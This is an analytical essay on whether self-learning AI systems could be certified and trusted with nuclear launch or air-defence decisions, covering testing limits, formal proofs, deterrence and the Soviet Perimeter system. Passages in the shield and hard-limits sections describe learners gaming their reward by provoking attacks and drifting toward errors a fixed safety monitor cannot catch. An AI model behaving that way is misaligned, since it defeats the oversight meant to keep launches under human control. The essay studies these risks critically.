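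This design is useful for air defence. The ship meets many contacts, most of them resemble earlier ones, and an officer can judge the unfamiliar ones if there is time. Nuclear launch does not fit the design's assumptions well. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, the most likely rate of serious nuclear crises was one every 50 years, so a guarantee about the long run offers little reassurance. Situations that look alike may also require opposite decisions. For example, a system would have needed Norway's notice, which never reached the radar crews, to immediately distinguish the 1995 research rocket from an attack.

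Nearly every nuclear crisis would be unfamiliar, so a cautious learner would have to ask the president what to do almost every time, which would put a person back in the loop. The president might not know the right answer either. Plaut and colleagues write that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether".

### Who approved the new rule?

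A machine's engagement rule is supposed to carry out the commanders' rules of engagement. If the system changes that rule during combat, it is following a rule that no commander approved. This is a problem of authority even if every update improves the system.

In the air-defence example, a commander may have watched tests in which the system held fire on every contact that resembled an airliner. A week into the war, it fires at such contacts, even though its 31% threshold is unchanged. Just Security raises a similar problem about a drone swarm whose targets scatter after a commander has approved the attack. If the attack then violates the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible.

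American policy is based on officials approving a particular system. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review after substantial changes, and the Department of Defense requires appropriate tests after smaller ones. *DOD Policy Ignores Machine Learning*, a commentary from the military communications association AFCEA, objects that testing after every software change rules out machine learning. That is a real drawback, especially when enemies change their tactics every week. But the objection also confirms that the policy does not let a weapon approve its own changes.

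The White House ordered the directive updated partly so that AI systems "respect the chain of command". Its 2026 memorandum defines that chain as a succession of individuals who exercise authority, direction and control, so a learning system is not part of it, though it can carry out those individuals' decisions.

Defenders of learning weapons can answer that people learn too. A lieutenant who has spent a week under attack will probably shoot sooner, and nobody reviews the lieutenant again. By the same reasoning, commanders could approve a weapon's learning process in advance, along with whatever behavior it produces.

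The comparison has limits, because a lieutenant can explain a decision, question an order and face a court martial. When a ceasefire begins, the commander can tell the lieutenant, but the system in the example would keep firing unless someone reset it. Approving an open-ended learning process in advance also means approving rules that nobody has seen. Advance approval makes sense if the commander can review everything the system might learn. For instance, an officer could let it adjust its firing range between 15 and 20 kilometres after checking that every setting in between is acceptable.

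The problem is most serious for nuclear weapons, because in the United States only the president can order their use. A president could in principle approve a fixed launch rule in advance, knowing exactly what it was. The rule might be reckless, but it would still be the president's decision. If a learning system later revised the rule, the system would in effect decide when the country went to nuclear war. This argument from presidential authority therefore applies only to systems that learn, and people who oppose fixed automated launch need other reasons.

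### Do hard limits make learning safe?

Engineers can address many of these worries by letting a system learn while a separate, fixed program checks each action and blocks any that would cross a limit. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) studied this approach, called run-time assurance, for a neural-network autopilot flying in formation. The safety program was meant to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a set area. F-16s already have a fixed program that takes control when a crash is imminent, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it has saved lives.

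This works well in flight because the limits concern things instruments can measure, such as distance and height. The safety program also has a safe alternative, such as turning away or climbing. Some similar limits would help an air-defence system. They could prevent it from firing outside a zone, for example, or from firing more than four missiles before an officer resets it. The missile cap would have stopped the learner in the example after four airliners instead of 199.

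Limits are weaker when they depend on identity or intent. A rule against firing at any aircraft with a civilian transponder code would protect most airliners, but attackers could copy the code, and the rule would then stop the learner from firing at them. The rule also would not protect a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, like the British Tornado in 2003. Limits also don't change what the learner is rewarded for, so if provoking attacks raises its score, it will keep provoking them in any way the limits allow.

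For nuclear launch, the limit that matters is to launch only if the attack is real. No instrument measures that directly, and a program that could check it would have to solve the original problem of telling a real attack from a false warning. A simpler limit could forbid any launch until nuclear explosions have occurred on the country's own territory. That would prevent a launch on a false warning if the explosion sensors worked. But the protection would come from the fixed limit, and any freedom left to the learner would only add ways to go wrong after an explosion.

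Designers could instead let the learning system block a launch but never start one, so it could not cause a mistaken launch by itself. But an enemy might stage harmless alarms until the system learned to block every launch, including retaliation for a real attack.

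## Could a system that keeps learning be tested well enough to control a launch?

A government would need evidence that a learning system works before letting it launch nuclear weapons, or even block a launch. American warheads have to meet a numerical safety standard, and how engineers meet it shows how hard that evidence would be to get.

### The safety standard for nuclear warheads

In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two nuclear bombs fell. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* recounts that one bomb had four safety mechanisms. The break-up and the fall damaged or activated three of them, and a single low-voltage switch prevented a detonation. An early Pentagon study had assumed that the public would accept a yearly risk of one in 100,000 for an accidental hydrogen-bomb explosion and one in 125 for a smaller atomic bomb.

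In 1968, after bombers carrying nuclear weapons had also crashed in Spain and Greenland, the Pentagon official Carl Walske set much stricter limits. Under the Walske criteria, the chance that faulty components cause a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed

- one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime, in normal storage and operation;
- one in a million per accident, such as a fire or a plane crash.

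Both limits apply only until the warhead receives its prearm signal, which has to come before the final arming steps. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) explains that in Walske's letter this signal was the acceleration of the launch itself. The criteria therefore do not cover the decision to launch. But a mistaken launch could set off many warheads at once, so it would be strange to accept much weaker evidence for a machine that makes that decision.

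Engineers do not establish these odds by testing alone. A safety group at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, found that too few weapons had been in accidents for statistics to be useful. When the group exposed parts to fire and impact, circuit boards melted and shorted, and switches closed by themselves. According to Wolfgang, testing could hardly verify odds of even one in a million, because it would use up more parts than the laboratories would ever build into weapons.

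Sandia's engineers relied on design instead. A "strong link" is a switch that opens the path to the detonator only when it receives a complex signal that accidents are extremely unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a part the weapon needs to explode, and a fire destroys it before the strong link can fail. If two such safety subsystems each fail in one of every 1,000 accidents, and they fail independently, both will fail in one accident in a million. A third such subsystem lowers the rate to one in a billion. Weaver warns that independence becomes harder to achieve as a design grows more complex.

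This method works because a metal part melts at a known temperature, even in an accident nobody foresaw. Engineers have no comparable law for predicting how a learned policy will respond to an unfamiliar warning.

### How many clean tests would be enough?

Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in each test, and the tests are independent. The chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when

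n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

After n tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced a run without failures less than 5% of the time. This is called the rule of three. It relies on ln(1 − p) being close to −p when the failure rate p is small.

After 300 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%. To show that the rate is at most one in a billion, engineers would need three billion tests without a failure, which would take 95 years at one test a second. If one test failed, they would need about 4.7 billion in total.

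In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli worked through the same problem for aircraft control software. If a program fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

The two NASA researchers also examined whether testers could shorten the wait by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. In one program, the rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

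Another option is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output most of them agree on. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together about three times in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, apparently because programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult.

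Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking how much a clean record should change someone's mind. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of t more clean years after t₀ clean years is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After ten years without a failure, the chance of another ten without one is 50%, and the chance of another 50 is about 17%. An observer may have good reasons to expect better odds, but then most of the confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the test.

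In an exception that matters for nuclear launch, Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish very high reliability for a system that rarely has to act but that engineers can test quickly. If the system takes one input a month and each test lasts a tenth of a second, their estimate of the testing time falls to 16 days.

A launch system might qualify. In the earlier warning example, the chance of an attack is one in a million per day, so an alarm meets the 99% threshold for retaliation if false alarms occur at most about once in 100 million days. By the rule of three, testing for that rate requires 300 million simulated days without a false alarm. At one second per simulated day, the test would take nine and a half years on one computer or about three and a half days on 1,000 computers, which a government could easily afford.

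### Why simulated attacks do not fill the gap

The rule of three applies only if the tests are a fair sample of the situations the system will meet, but simulated days are drawn from the situations the simulator's designers thought of.

Suppose one real day in a million includes a situation the simulator never produces, and the system wrongly launches on half of those days. It then fails on one day in two million, 50 times the rate in the launch example. The engineers would never see this failure in simulation, whether they ran 300 million days or 300 trillion.

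The false alarms of the Cold War were mostly of this kind. Engineers can now add the faulty chip of 1980 and the sunlit clouds of 1983 to a simulator, but only because they have already happened. Sandia's engineers had a similar experience when they burned their circuit boards, but they could run that test in a laboratory. Nobody can stage a nuclear crisis with a real enemy to find out which assumptions are wrong.

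Training a system in the simulator used to test it makes the test even weaker. If the simulator's missiles always fly a little too smoothly, the system may learn to treat that smoothness as a sign of an attack. It would then score very well in the simulator but miss real missiles.

Recorded alarms are more realistic, but serious ones are rare. Suppose a system correctly rejected all four of the false alarms that led to threat assessment conferences in 1979 and early 1980. With so few cases, the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/4), gives an upper limit of about 53% on its failure rate, so it could still fail on half of all such alarms. Correctly rejecting the alarms from all 3,703 routine conferences in the same period would lower the limit to 0.08%, but only for routine alarms.

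People have not passed such a test either. Sixty years without a mistaken launch imply only an upper limit of about 5% a year on the risk under the existing arrangements. It would be fairer to require a machine to do better than the people it replaces. Barrett and colleagues put the median risk of a launch on a false warning at 0.9% a year. A government would need about 333 years of real use without a mistaken launch to show that a machine was safer than that. Nobody knows exactly how safe the current system is, and a state that replaced it could not find out in any useful time whether the machine was safer.

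### What changes when the system keeps learning

Everything so far applies to a policy that no longer changes. A system that keeps learning has a further problem, because each update changes the policy and the earlier tests covered only the old version. Butler and Finelli note that a system whose failure rate changes over time would need even more testing than one whose rate is constant.

Defenders of online learning could answer that one update changes very little, so most of the earlier test evidence should still apply. If the old policy fails in at most a share p of situations, and the update changes the decision in a share δ of situations, the new policy fails in at most a share p + δ. Engineers can estimate δ by giving both policies the same inputs and counting how often they disagree, without knowing the right answers.

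However, showing that δ is below one in a billion requires three billion comparisons without a disagreement, as many tests as before. Small changes also add up. If each of 1,000 updates alters one decision in a billion, the final policy may differ from the tested policy on one decision in a million.

A harmful update may also leave every decision unchanged at first. In the air-defence example, the first six hits on the ship changed the system's estimates but not its decisions, so comparing its decisions on airliner-like contacts before and after any of those updates would have shown no difference. The seventh update reversed the decision for all such contacts.

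Engineers could try to certify the learning process instead of each policy it produces. For each test, they would run the system through a whole history of contacts, hits and corrections, then check what it had learned. With ten kinds of contact, there are 10^20 possible sequences of just 20 contacts, so they could test only a sample. A random sample can measure how the system does on an average history, but an enemy trying to mislead it will choose a history far from average, which the test result does not cover.

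### What the Pentagon's rules require after a change

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* has required new tests after changes since it was issued in 2012, but the version that replaced it in 2023 words the requirement differently. The table compares the two. A regression test repeats earlier tests to check that a change has not broken anything.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
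| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Changes after initial operational testing | Tests of any further change | "Appropriate" tests, as the Pentagon's test director orders |
| Method for software | A regression test | "Best-available" methods |
| New operating states | Tests of each one | "Tailored" tests, as the test director orders |
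| Substantially different algorithms | No specific rule | New senior review if the change goes beyond what officials approved |

The newer version gives the test director more discretion and has stricter approval requirements. "Sufficient confidence" is also more accurate, since no amount of testing can ensure that a weapon will work as anticipated.

Neither version was written for a weapon that changes itself, and it is unclear how the rule on operating states would apply to one. The U.S. Department of Defense defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system." If that includes the numbers a system has learned, every update creates a new operating state, and a weapon that updated itself after each engagement could need new tests several times an hour. If the definition excludes those numbers, the general rule on further changes still applies, and the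 test director would have to decide which updates matter.

The directive's 2023 text does support frequent retraining by people. Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data, and officials must see this demonstrated before the system is fielded, so that engineers can correct unintended behaviour. The pending revision could change any of these clauses.

Software in nuclear weapon systems has to meet tighter rules. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022) applies to software that handles signals to arm or launch a weapon. These signals must begin with a deliberate human action, and the software needs two distinct human affirmations before it issues the final launch signal. Under the manual, designers should avoid systems that prearm a weapon unless an operator stops them, which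 would rule out having a person merely on the loop at that step. If the software detects an unauthorised change to its own code while running, it must stop all such signals and return to a safe state.

The manual restricts even routine changes to where a device stores its data. Flash memory wears out with repeated use, so ordinary devices move data around to spread the wear. The manual generally bars this for data that could affect the critical signals, because changing the addresses reduces confidence in earlier checks. Developers may do it if they test every possible combination of addresses. A system that keeps learning would change the content of its data as well as the location, and nobody could test every combination. Even if someone authorised the learning in advance, the changes would still reduce confidence in earlier checks.

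The manual may have changed since then. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) reported that staff were working on a new version in June 2025 and expected to publish it later that year.

### Could a fixed program watch the learner?

Engineers may only need to certify the fixed safety program, often called a shield, that blocks a learning system's forbidden actions. The shield's test results would stay valid however much the learning system changed. But a shield for nuclear launch would have to judge whether an apparent attack was real, mostly from the same sensor data the learning system uses.

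That makes it hard to multiply the probabilities as Sandia does. Suppose the learner wrongly calls for a launch on one alarm in 1,000, and the shield fails to block one wrongful launch in 1,000. If these errors are independent, a wrongful launch gets through on one alarm in a million. If 1% of the learner's errors come from false data that also makes the shield fail, the rate rises to about 11 in a million.

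Learning can make the learner's errors and the shield's errors less independent over time. If the learner loses reward whenever the shield blocks an action, it will shift towards actions the shield allows, so its remaining mistakes will increasingly be ones the shield cannot catch.

A runtime monitor checks for signs that the system is outside the conditions it was tested in, such as readings unlike any in its training data, and if it finds any, hands control to a person or a simpler rule. A ship could use one to switch its air-defence system back to the last tested policy. In a nuclear crisis, a monitor would hand over control almost every time, just as a cautious learner would keep asking the president for help. This is reasonable for a state whose submarines can retaliate later, but it leaves the automated system little to do.

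The best compromise is probably to let a copy of the system learn while the tested version stays in charge. Engineers test the copy and swap it in only if it passes, much as the X-62A team retrained its dogfighting agents between flights. The delay could be harmful in air defence, where an enemy may change tactics overnight, but it would do almost no harm in nuclear launch, because there is no stream of real attacks to learn from. However, each version stays fixed while it is in charge, so a nuclear force that adopted this arrangement would have given up online learning.

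### What formal proof can and cannot establish

A formal proof is not limited by the rule of three because it covers every possible input instead of a sample. Engineers write a specification, which states exactly what the program must or must not do. They then prove that the code meets it, and another program checks every step of the proof.

Until recently, formal verification took too much work for most projects. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) estimates that verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. With AI, such work takes far less human labor. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its Claude model proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at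 Google used AI agents to write about 6.5 million lines of proof about the software behind Signal, the encrypted messaging service.

For any property that engineers can specify, these results greatly weaken the 1993 papers' arguments. They could also help with retesting. If an AI can redo a proof within hours of each change, engineers no longer have to rely on evidence about an older version.

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs show that the programs end normally, without a crash or memory error. They cover inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of the computer the programs run on. A program could meet that specification and still calculate the wrong answer. The Signal proofs also rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions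 that readers have to trust. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the difficult part.

For a launch system, someone would have to specify what counts as a real attack. A first version might require both satellites and radars to report at least 100 missiles heading for the country. An AI could probably prove that a program launches only when it receives such reports. The proof would still hold if data from a realistic exercise got into both streams and the program launched in response, because those reports would meet the specification.

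The designers could add conditions, for example that no exercise is under way, but each condition needs another input, which a fault or an enemy could falsify. More inputs would make a mistake less likely, but two situations could still produce identical inputs when only one of them is an attack. A deterministic program gives the same answer in both, so it must be wrong in one, whatever has been proved about it. An officer with only those inputs would do no better, but an officer may think of a source that nobody listed in advance, such as a phone call to the Norwegian government about a rocket.

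### What officials could certify

A frozen policy, together with the ordinary software around it, could be approved for several useful tasks. The table gives examples, the second of which uses the rule of three.

| What officials would certify | Evidence | Possible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software never sends a launch order without a valid code and two human actions | Formal proof | Yes |
| An air-defence policy fires at fewer than one in 10,000 harmless contacts | 30,000 clean tests on representative radar tracks | Yes, for similar traffic |
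| A classifier recognises the heat of known rockets | Recordings of real launches | Yes, for those rockets and sensors |
| A launch policy makes at most one false launch decision in 100 million days | Simulated days | Only for the simulator |
| A launch policy can tell a real attack from every false one | No complete specification exists | No |

A frozen policy can still fail when the world around it changes. A classifier that passed its tests in 2026 may fail in 2028 because the enemy has a new missile or a new satellite views the launch sites from another angle. Approval should therefore list the sensors, targets and conditions that the tests covered, and it should lapse when they change. Officers on a ship could notice many such changes in daily use and send the system back for testing. A launch policy would go years without a real decision to make, so a mistaken launch might be the first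 sign that its approval was out of date.

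## Would automated launch make deterrence stronger?

Supporters of automated launch argue that a machine could deter an attack better than a president alone, because an enemy would find its threat easier to believe and because it could respond before incoming warheads killed the people who give the orders. If the system went years without making a real decision, it would be working as they intend, since its purpose is to prevent an attack.

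### A threat that nobody can call off

Suppose two states can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. If one threatens to use nuclear weapons unless the other stays out of a war, the other may suspect a bluff, since carrying out the threat would be suicidal. Even a state's threat to retaliate is somewhat doubtful, because destroying the enemy's cities would not restore its own.

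Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped Cold War nuclear strategy, compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because only the other driver can then prevent a crash. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) recounts another of Schelling's examples, in which two mountain climbers are tied together. One climber's threat to jump is hard to believe because both would die. But if he moves closer to the edge, he might slip, and his companion may give in to avoid that risk.

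In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn imagined an extreme version of this idea, a Doomsday Machine whose computer would destroy all human life if it detected a nuclear attack. Few threats could be more frightening or harder to call off, but Kahn rejected the machine because nobody could control it.

That objection also applies to less extreme systems. Suppose the chance of a deliberate nuclear attack is one in 1,000 a year, and automated retaliation would halve it. Automation would then make nuclear war less likely only if it added less than one mistaken launch every 2,000 years on average. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate for mistaken American or Russian launches under existing arrangements is 18 times that limit. By the rule of three, showing from experience with 95% confidence that a machine met the limit would take about 6,000 years without a mistaken launch.

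### Do people believe automated threats?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the commitment argument in three survey experiments, published as *Delegating Destruction* (2026). In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, people keep control of the launch, while in the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

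In the first survey, respondents were told explicitly that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second and third surveys omitted this to make the contrast less stark. Each member of the public saw one version, while members of Parliament (MPs) saw both in random order.

| Effect of automation | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
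| Number of people | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia carries out its threat | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | No difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for defying the threat | Significantly lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference |

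In the first survey, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the human one. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported defying Putin, depending on the version.

The MPs' answers are harder to interpret, because the MPs were more willing to back down from the automated threat even though they thought it no more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less confident in their estimates of what a machine would do, or may have expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down from a machine. The surveys did not test either explanation.

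The results support a modest form of the commitment argument. But survey participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and a real government would have trouble proving that it had given one. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that states would be unlikely to share the system's source code, since an enemy could search it for weaknesses. States would also have a reason to bluff, because pretending to have such a system might bring the same advantage without the danger.

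They reply that the enemy need not be certain that a machine is in charge. Suppose an enemy government would back down if it thought the chance of a nuclear strike was above 20%. Suppose it also thinks a human leader would carry out the threat 5% of the time and a machine always would. It would then back down if it thought there was more than about a 16% chance that a machine was in charge.

According to Schwartz and Horowitz, a state might automate nuclear launch because it fears an attack on its leaders, fears sudden defeat in a conventional war sped up by AI, or is already losing. But in their experiment, a state makes the threat to protect its own invasion. If automation makes threats more effective, it can help aggressors as well as defenders, and an aggressor's success might persuade other states to automate too. If both sides in a crisis did so, neither could back down to prevent a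 nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that NATO countries should not build such systems themselves.

### Perimeter, the Soviet dead hand

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a partly automated system officially named Perimeter and sometimes called Dead Hand. Much of what is publicly known about it comes from former Soviet officials. A Pentagon contractor interviewed many of them about Soviet strategy for a 1995 study, which the National Security Archive published in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials* (2009). Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had helped build Perimeter, described it to the journalist Nicholas Thompson for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009).

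Thompson explained the sequence in a radio interview carried by KPBS (2009), and Schwartz and Horowitz give a similar account:

1. Someone at the defence ministry switches the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors look for the radiation, ground shocks and air pressure that would show a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they find one, the system checks whether it can still reach the leadership. If it can, it shuts off.
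4. If it can't, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.
5. If that person decides to launch, special missiles take off and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces.

So Perimeter kept people involved at the start and end of the process. The person in the bunker might have been a senior minister or, as Gizmodo puts it, a 25-year-old junior officer. Thompson doubted that a soldier trained to follow checklists would refuse to launch after seeing evidence that his country had been destroyed. When asked what he would do, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

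Not everyone accepts that a person made the final launch decision in Russia's Perimeter system. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes a system in which losing contact with the leadership leads directly to a launch. Perimeter's present form is even less certain. A former commander of Russia's missile forces has said that it still works and that Russia has improved it, but the public cannot check this.

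The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, which makes no sense if its purpose was to frighten the United States, because a system cannot deter anyone who doesn't know about it. When Thompson told James Woolsey, a former CIA director, about it in 2009, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* Lowther and McGiffin say that Washington eventually learned of Perimeter and signalled that it would not directly target Soviet leaders.

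*The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (The Dish, 2009) quotes another explanation from Thompson. The Soviets feared that the Americans might disable Perimeter if they knew about it, but they also built it "to deter themselves". Leaders who trusted the system had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because they expected it to retaliate even if they died. Perimeter is therefore weak evidence that automated threats deter enemies, but it supports the idea that assured retaliation can give leaders time to wait.

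### An American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed an American system in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019). They argue mainly that warning time keeps shrinking. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might arrive six minutes after launch, less than half the time a submarine's ballistic missile takes. The president might not have time to detect the attack, decide on a response and send the order.

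They proposed that the president choose responses in advance. An AI system would detect an attack, match it to one of the approved responses and give the order. They did not insist on automation, and also considered three alternatives: making forces better able to survive a first strike, attacking pre-emptively, and placing American missiles close enough to an enemy to push it into arms talks.

Under the system described in their 2024 article, a new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the chosen response that best matched the attack, and in automatic mode it would carry out that response. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy about the switch. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would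 step in if they disagreed.

Perimeter is a poor precedent for the automatic mode. Its sensors looked for nuclear explosions, while Lowther and McGiffin's system could respond to weapons still in flight. Their system would automate launch on warning, which makes a false launch more likely. The algorithms could also all be wrong if they received the same false data. If they disagreed during a six-minute attack, the person who had to step in would have even less time than the president has now.

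O'Brien (2019) argues in *Whither Skynet?* that new weapons have not changed the situation much. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but he says it is slower over a long flight and so gives leaders more time. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, threatens coastal cities and ports but cannot reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could reach Washington with little warning, but the same was true during the Cold War.

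Even if a missile could arrive in six minutes, the United States would not have to respond that quickly, because submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate days later. Lowther (2019) answers in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that the command system might not survive. If an attack destroyed both the normal communications and their backups, nobody could order the submarines to fire.

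The strongest part of the case for a dead hand is that an attack could kill the leaders who would order retaliation. That is a reason to make sure somebody can still give the order, which does not require speed. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, and letters of last resort for submarine captains, like those British prime ministers write. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated launch authority to others in some circumstances. An officer with that authority might launch without good reason, but delegation leaves the decision with a person who can wait and check.

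Attackers could also deceive an automated launch system. O'Brien warns that an enemy could feed false data to American sensors before a war and attack the sensors and networks during it. The enemy would not want to provoke a nuclear attack on itself, so it would more likely try to hide a strike than to fake one. But a terrorist group or another state might fake one to start a war between its enemies. A cyberattack meant to disrupt conventional forces could also lead to a launch if it cut off the leadership, which would meet one of Perimeter's two conditions for passing on launch authority.

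### Would a machine make fewer mistakes than a president?

Supporters also argue that people decide badly under pressure. A president would have to choose a response within minutes while being rushed to safety. Lowther and McGiffin add that presidents don't join the regular nuclear exercises, so they would face the decision without practice. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* lists overconfidence and three other biases that can distort leaders' judgement. Lowther complains that critics expect AI to be perfect, although people are "deeply flawed and prone to mistakes from stress".

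In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, host Jordan Schneider compares the problem to driving, where he already prefers a self-driving taxi to an average human driver. He expects AI to do much intelligence and targeting work better than people within five or ten years. If a machine made fewer mistaken launches than people, it would be hard to justify rejecting it for being imperfect.

In nuclear war, as Lowther and McGiffin concede, "there is no iterative learning process". Developers of self-driving cars can learn from millions of trips, but nobody can measure whether a machine would make better launch decisions than a president. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, told Schneider that using nuclear weapons is also a political decision. For example, a president has to consider whether an enemy would surrender or fight on, which nobody can determine from sensor data.

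AI may not correct people's mistakes even when it only advises. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) warns that current systems could amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information during a crisis. Still, helping a president practise and think through options in peacetime is a good idea, and manual mode would do that without giving the machine launch authority. Automatic mode is faster, but it removes the president's chance to notice that the attack does not fit any scenario prepared in advance.

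### Why the commitment argument requires a fixed rule

An enemy decides whether to attack by comparing two risks. Let r be the chance of a nuclear launch if the enemy attacks and s the chance if it does not. Holding back lowers the enemy's risk by r − s, so a good deterrent needs a high r and a low s. The enemy has to believe both that an attack will bring retaliation and that restraint will keep it safe.

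The figures below are invented.

| Who controls the launch | r | s | Reduction in risk from holding back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A leader who may be bluffing | 5% | 0% | 5 points |
| A machine with a fixed, known rule | 95% | 1% | 94 points |
| A machine that rewrites its rule | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

In this example, the adaptive machine still gives the enemy more reason to hold back than the leader does. Schelling's climber relies on unpredictability to frighten his companion, but he can step away from the edge once the companion gives in. With the adaptive machine, the enemy faces a 20% chance of a nuclear attack even if it complies fully, so it has a strong reason to destroy the machine first.

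The table also assumes that the enemy knows r and s. If the machine can rewrite its rule during a crisis, even the government that built it cannot predict those numbers. A president who announces that the system will retaliate against an attack cannot promise that it will still follow that rule when the attack comes.

Learning could even undo the commitment to retaliate. The reason for using a machine, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, is that a computer will carry out a threat even when doing so is irrational, unless its programming takes this into account. A reinforcement-learning system rewarded for saving lives would take it into account. In simulated wars, retaliating after a massive attack would often kill millions and save few, so the system would learn not to retaliate. An enemy who suspected this would have the same reason to doubt the machine as to doubt a human leader. If the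 designers instead rewarded retaliation, the system could earn more reward by treating doubtful warnings as attacks.

With a fixed rule, an enemy who knows exactly what triggers a launch can do anything short of that, or look for a way to attack without setting it off. An adaptive system might close such gaps, but a government can close them itself by changing the rule and announcing the change. It can also leave smaller attacks to human leaders, whose response the enemy cannot predict with certainty.

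Lowther and McGiffin want AI with "discrete capabilities that do not evolve into a sentient system", and the president would choose a fixed set of responses beforehand. The detection software would also have to be frozen. If it kept learning, what it counted as an attack would change, even though the instruction to retaliate against an attack stayed the same.

### States with small or vulnerable arsenals

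The argument for a faster launch is strongest for a country that could lose its whole arsenal in a first strike and weakest for one with submarines hidden at sea. Schwartz and Horowitz note that leaders without a secure second-strike capability might see automation as a way to deter an attack on themselves and their communications. India's 2025 strike near Pakistan's nuclear command centres shows how little time leaders can have to respond.

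The value of automated launch may depend on a country's politics as well as its geography. Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control, told ChinaTalk that automation would bring the United States substantial added risk and little benefit, because American officers train to carry out a president's order and the country has planned for the loss of its leaders. He thought an automated system might suit Russia better, since its government trusts its people less to use the weapons. The same distrust could make automation attractive to other authoritarian leaders.

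A state with a vulnerable arsenal could lose the ability to retaliate if it waits, so missing a real attack would be worse for it, and it has reason to launch on weaker evidence. But launching on a false alarm would still be disastrous, because a stronger enemy would probably destroy the state in response. Such a state may also have few sensors to check an alarm against. Automating its launch would remove the delay without making the warning more reliable.

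Mobile missiles, dispersed warheads and submarines would reduce the need to launch quickly, but they are expensive, and a poor state may not be able to protect enough of its weapons. A fixed system like Perimeter, which must detect nuclear explosions first and then leaves the decision to a person, would be less dangerous than automated launch on warning. But it helps only if some weapons survive the first strike, so it does not solve the problem for a state whose missiles are all at a few known bases.

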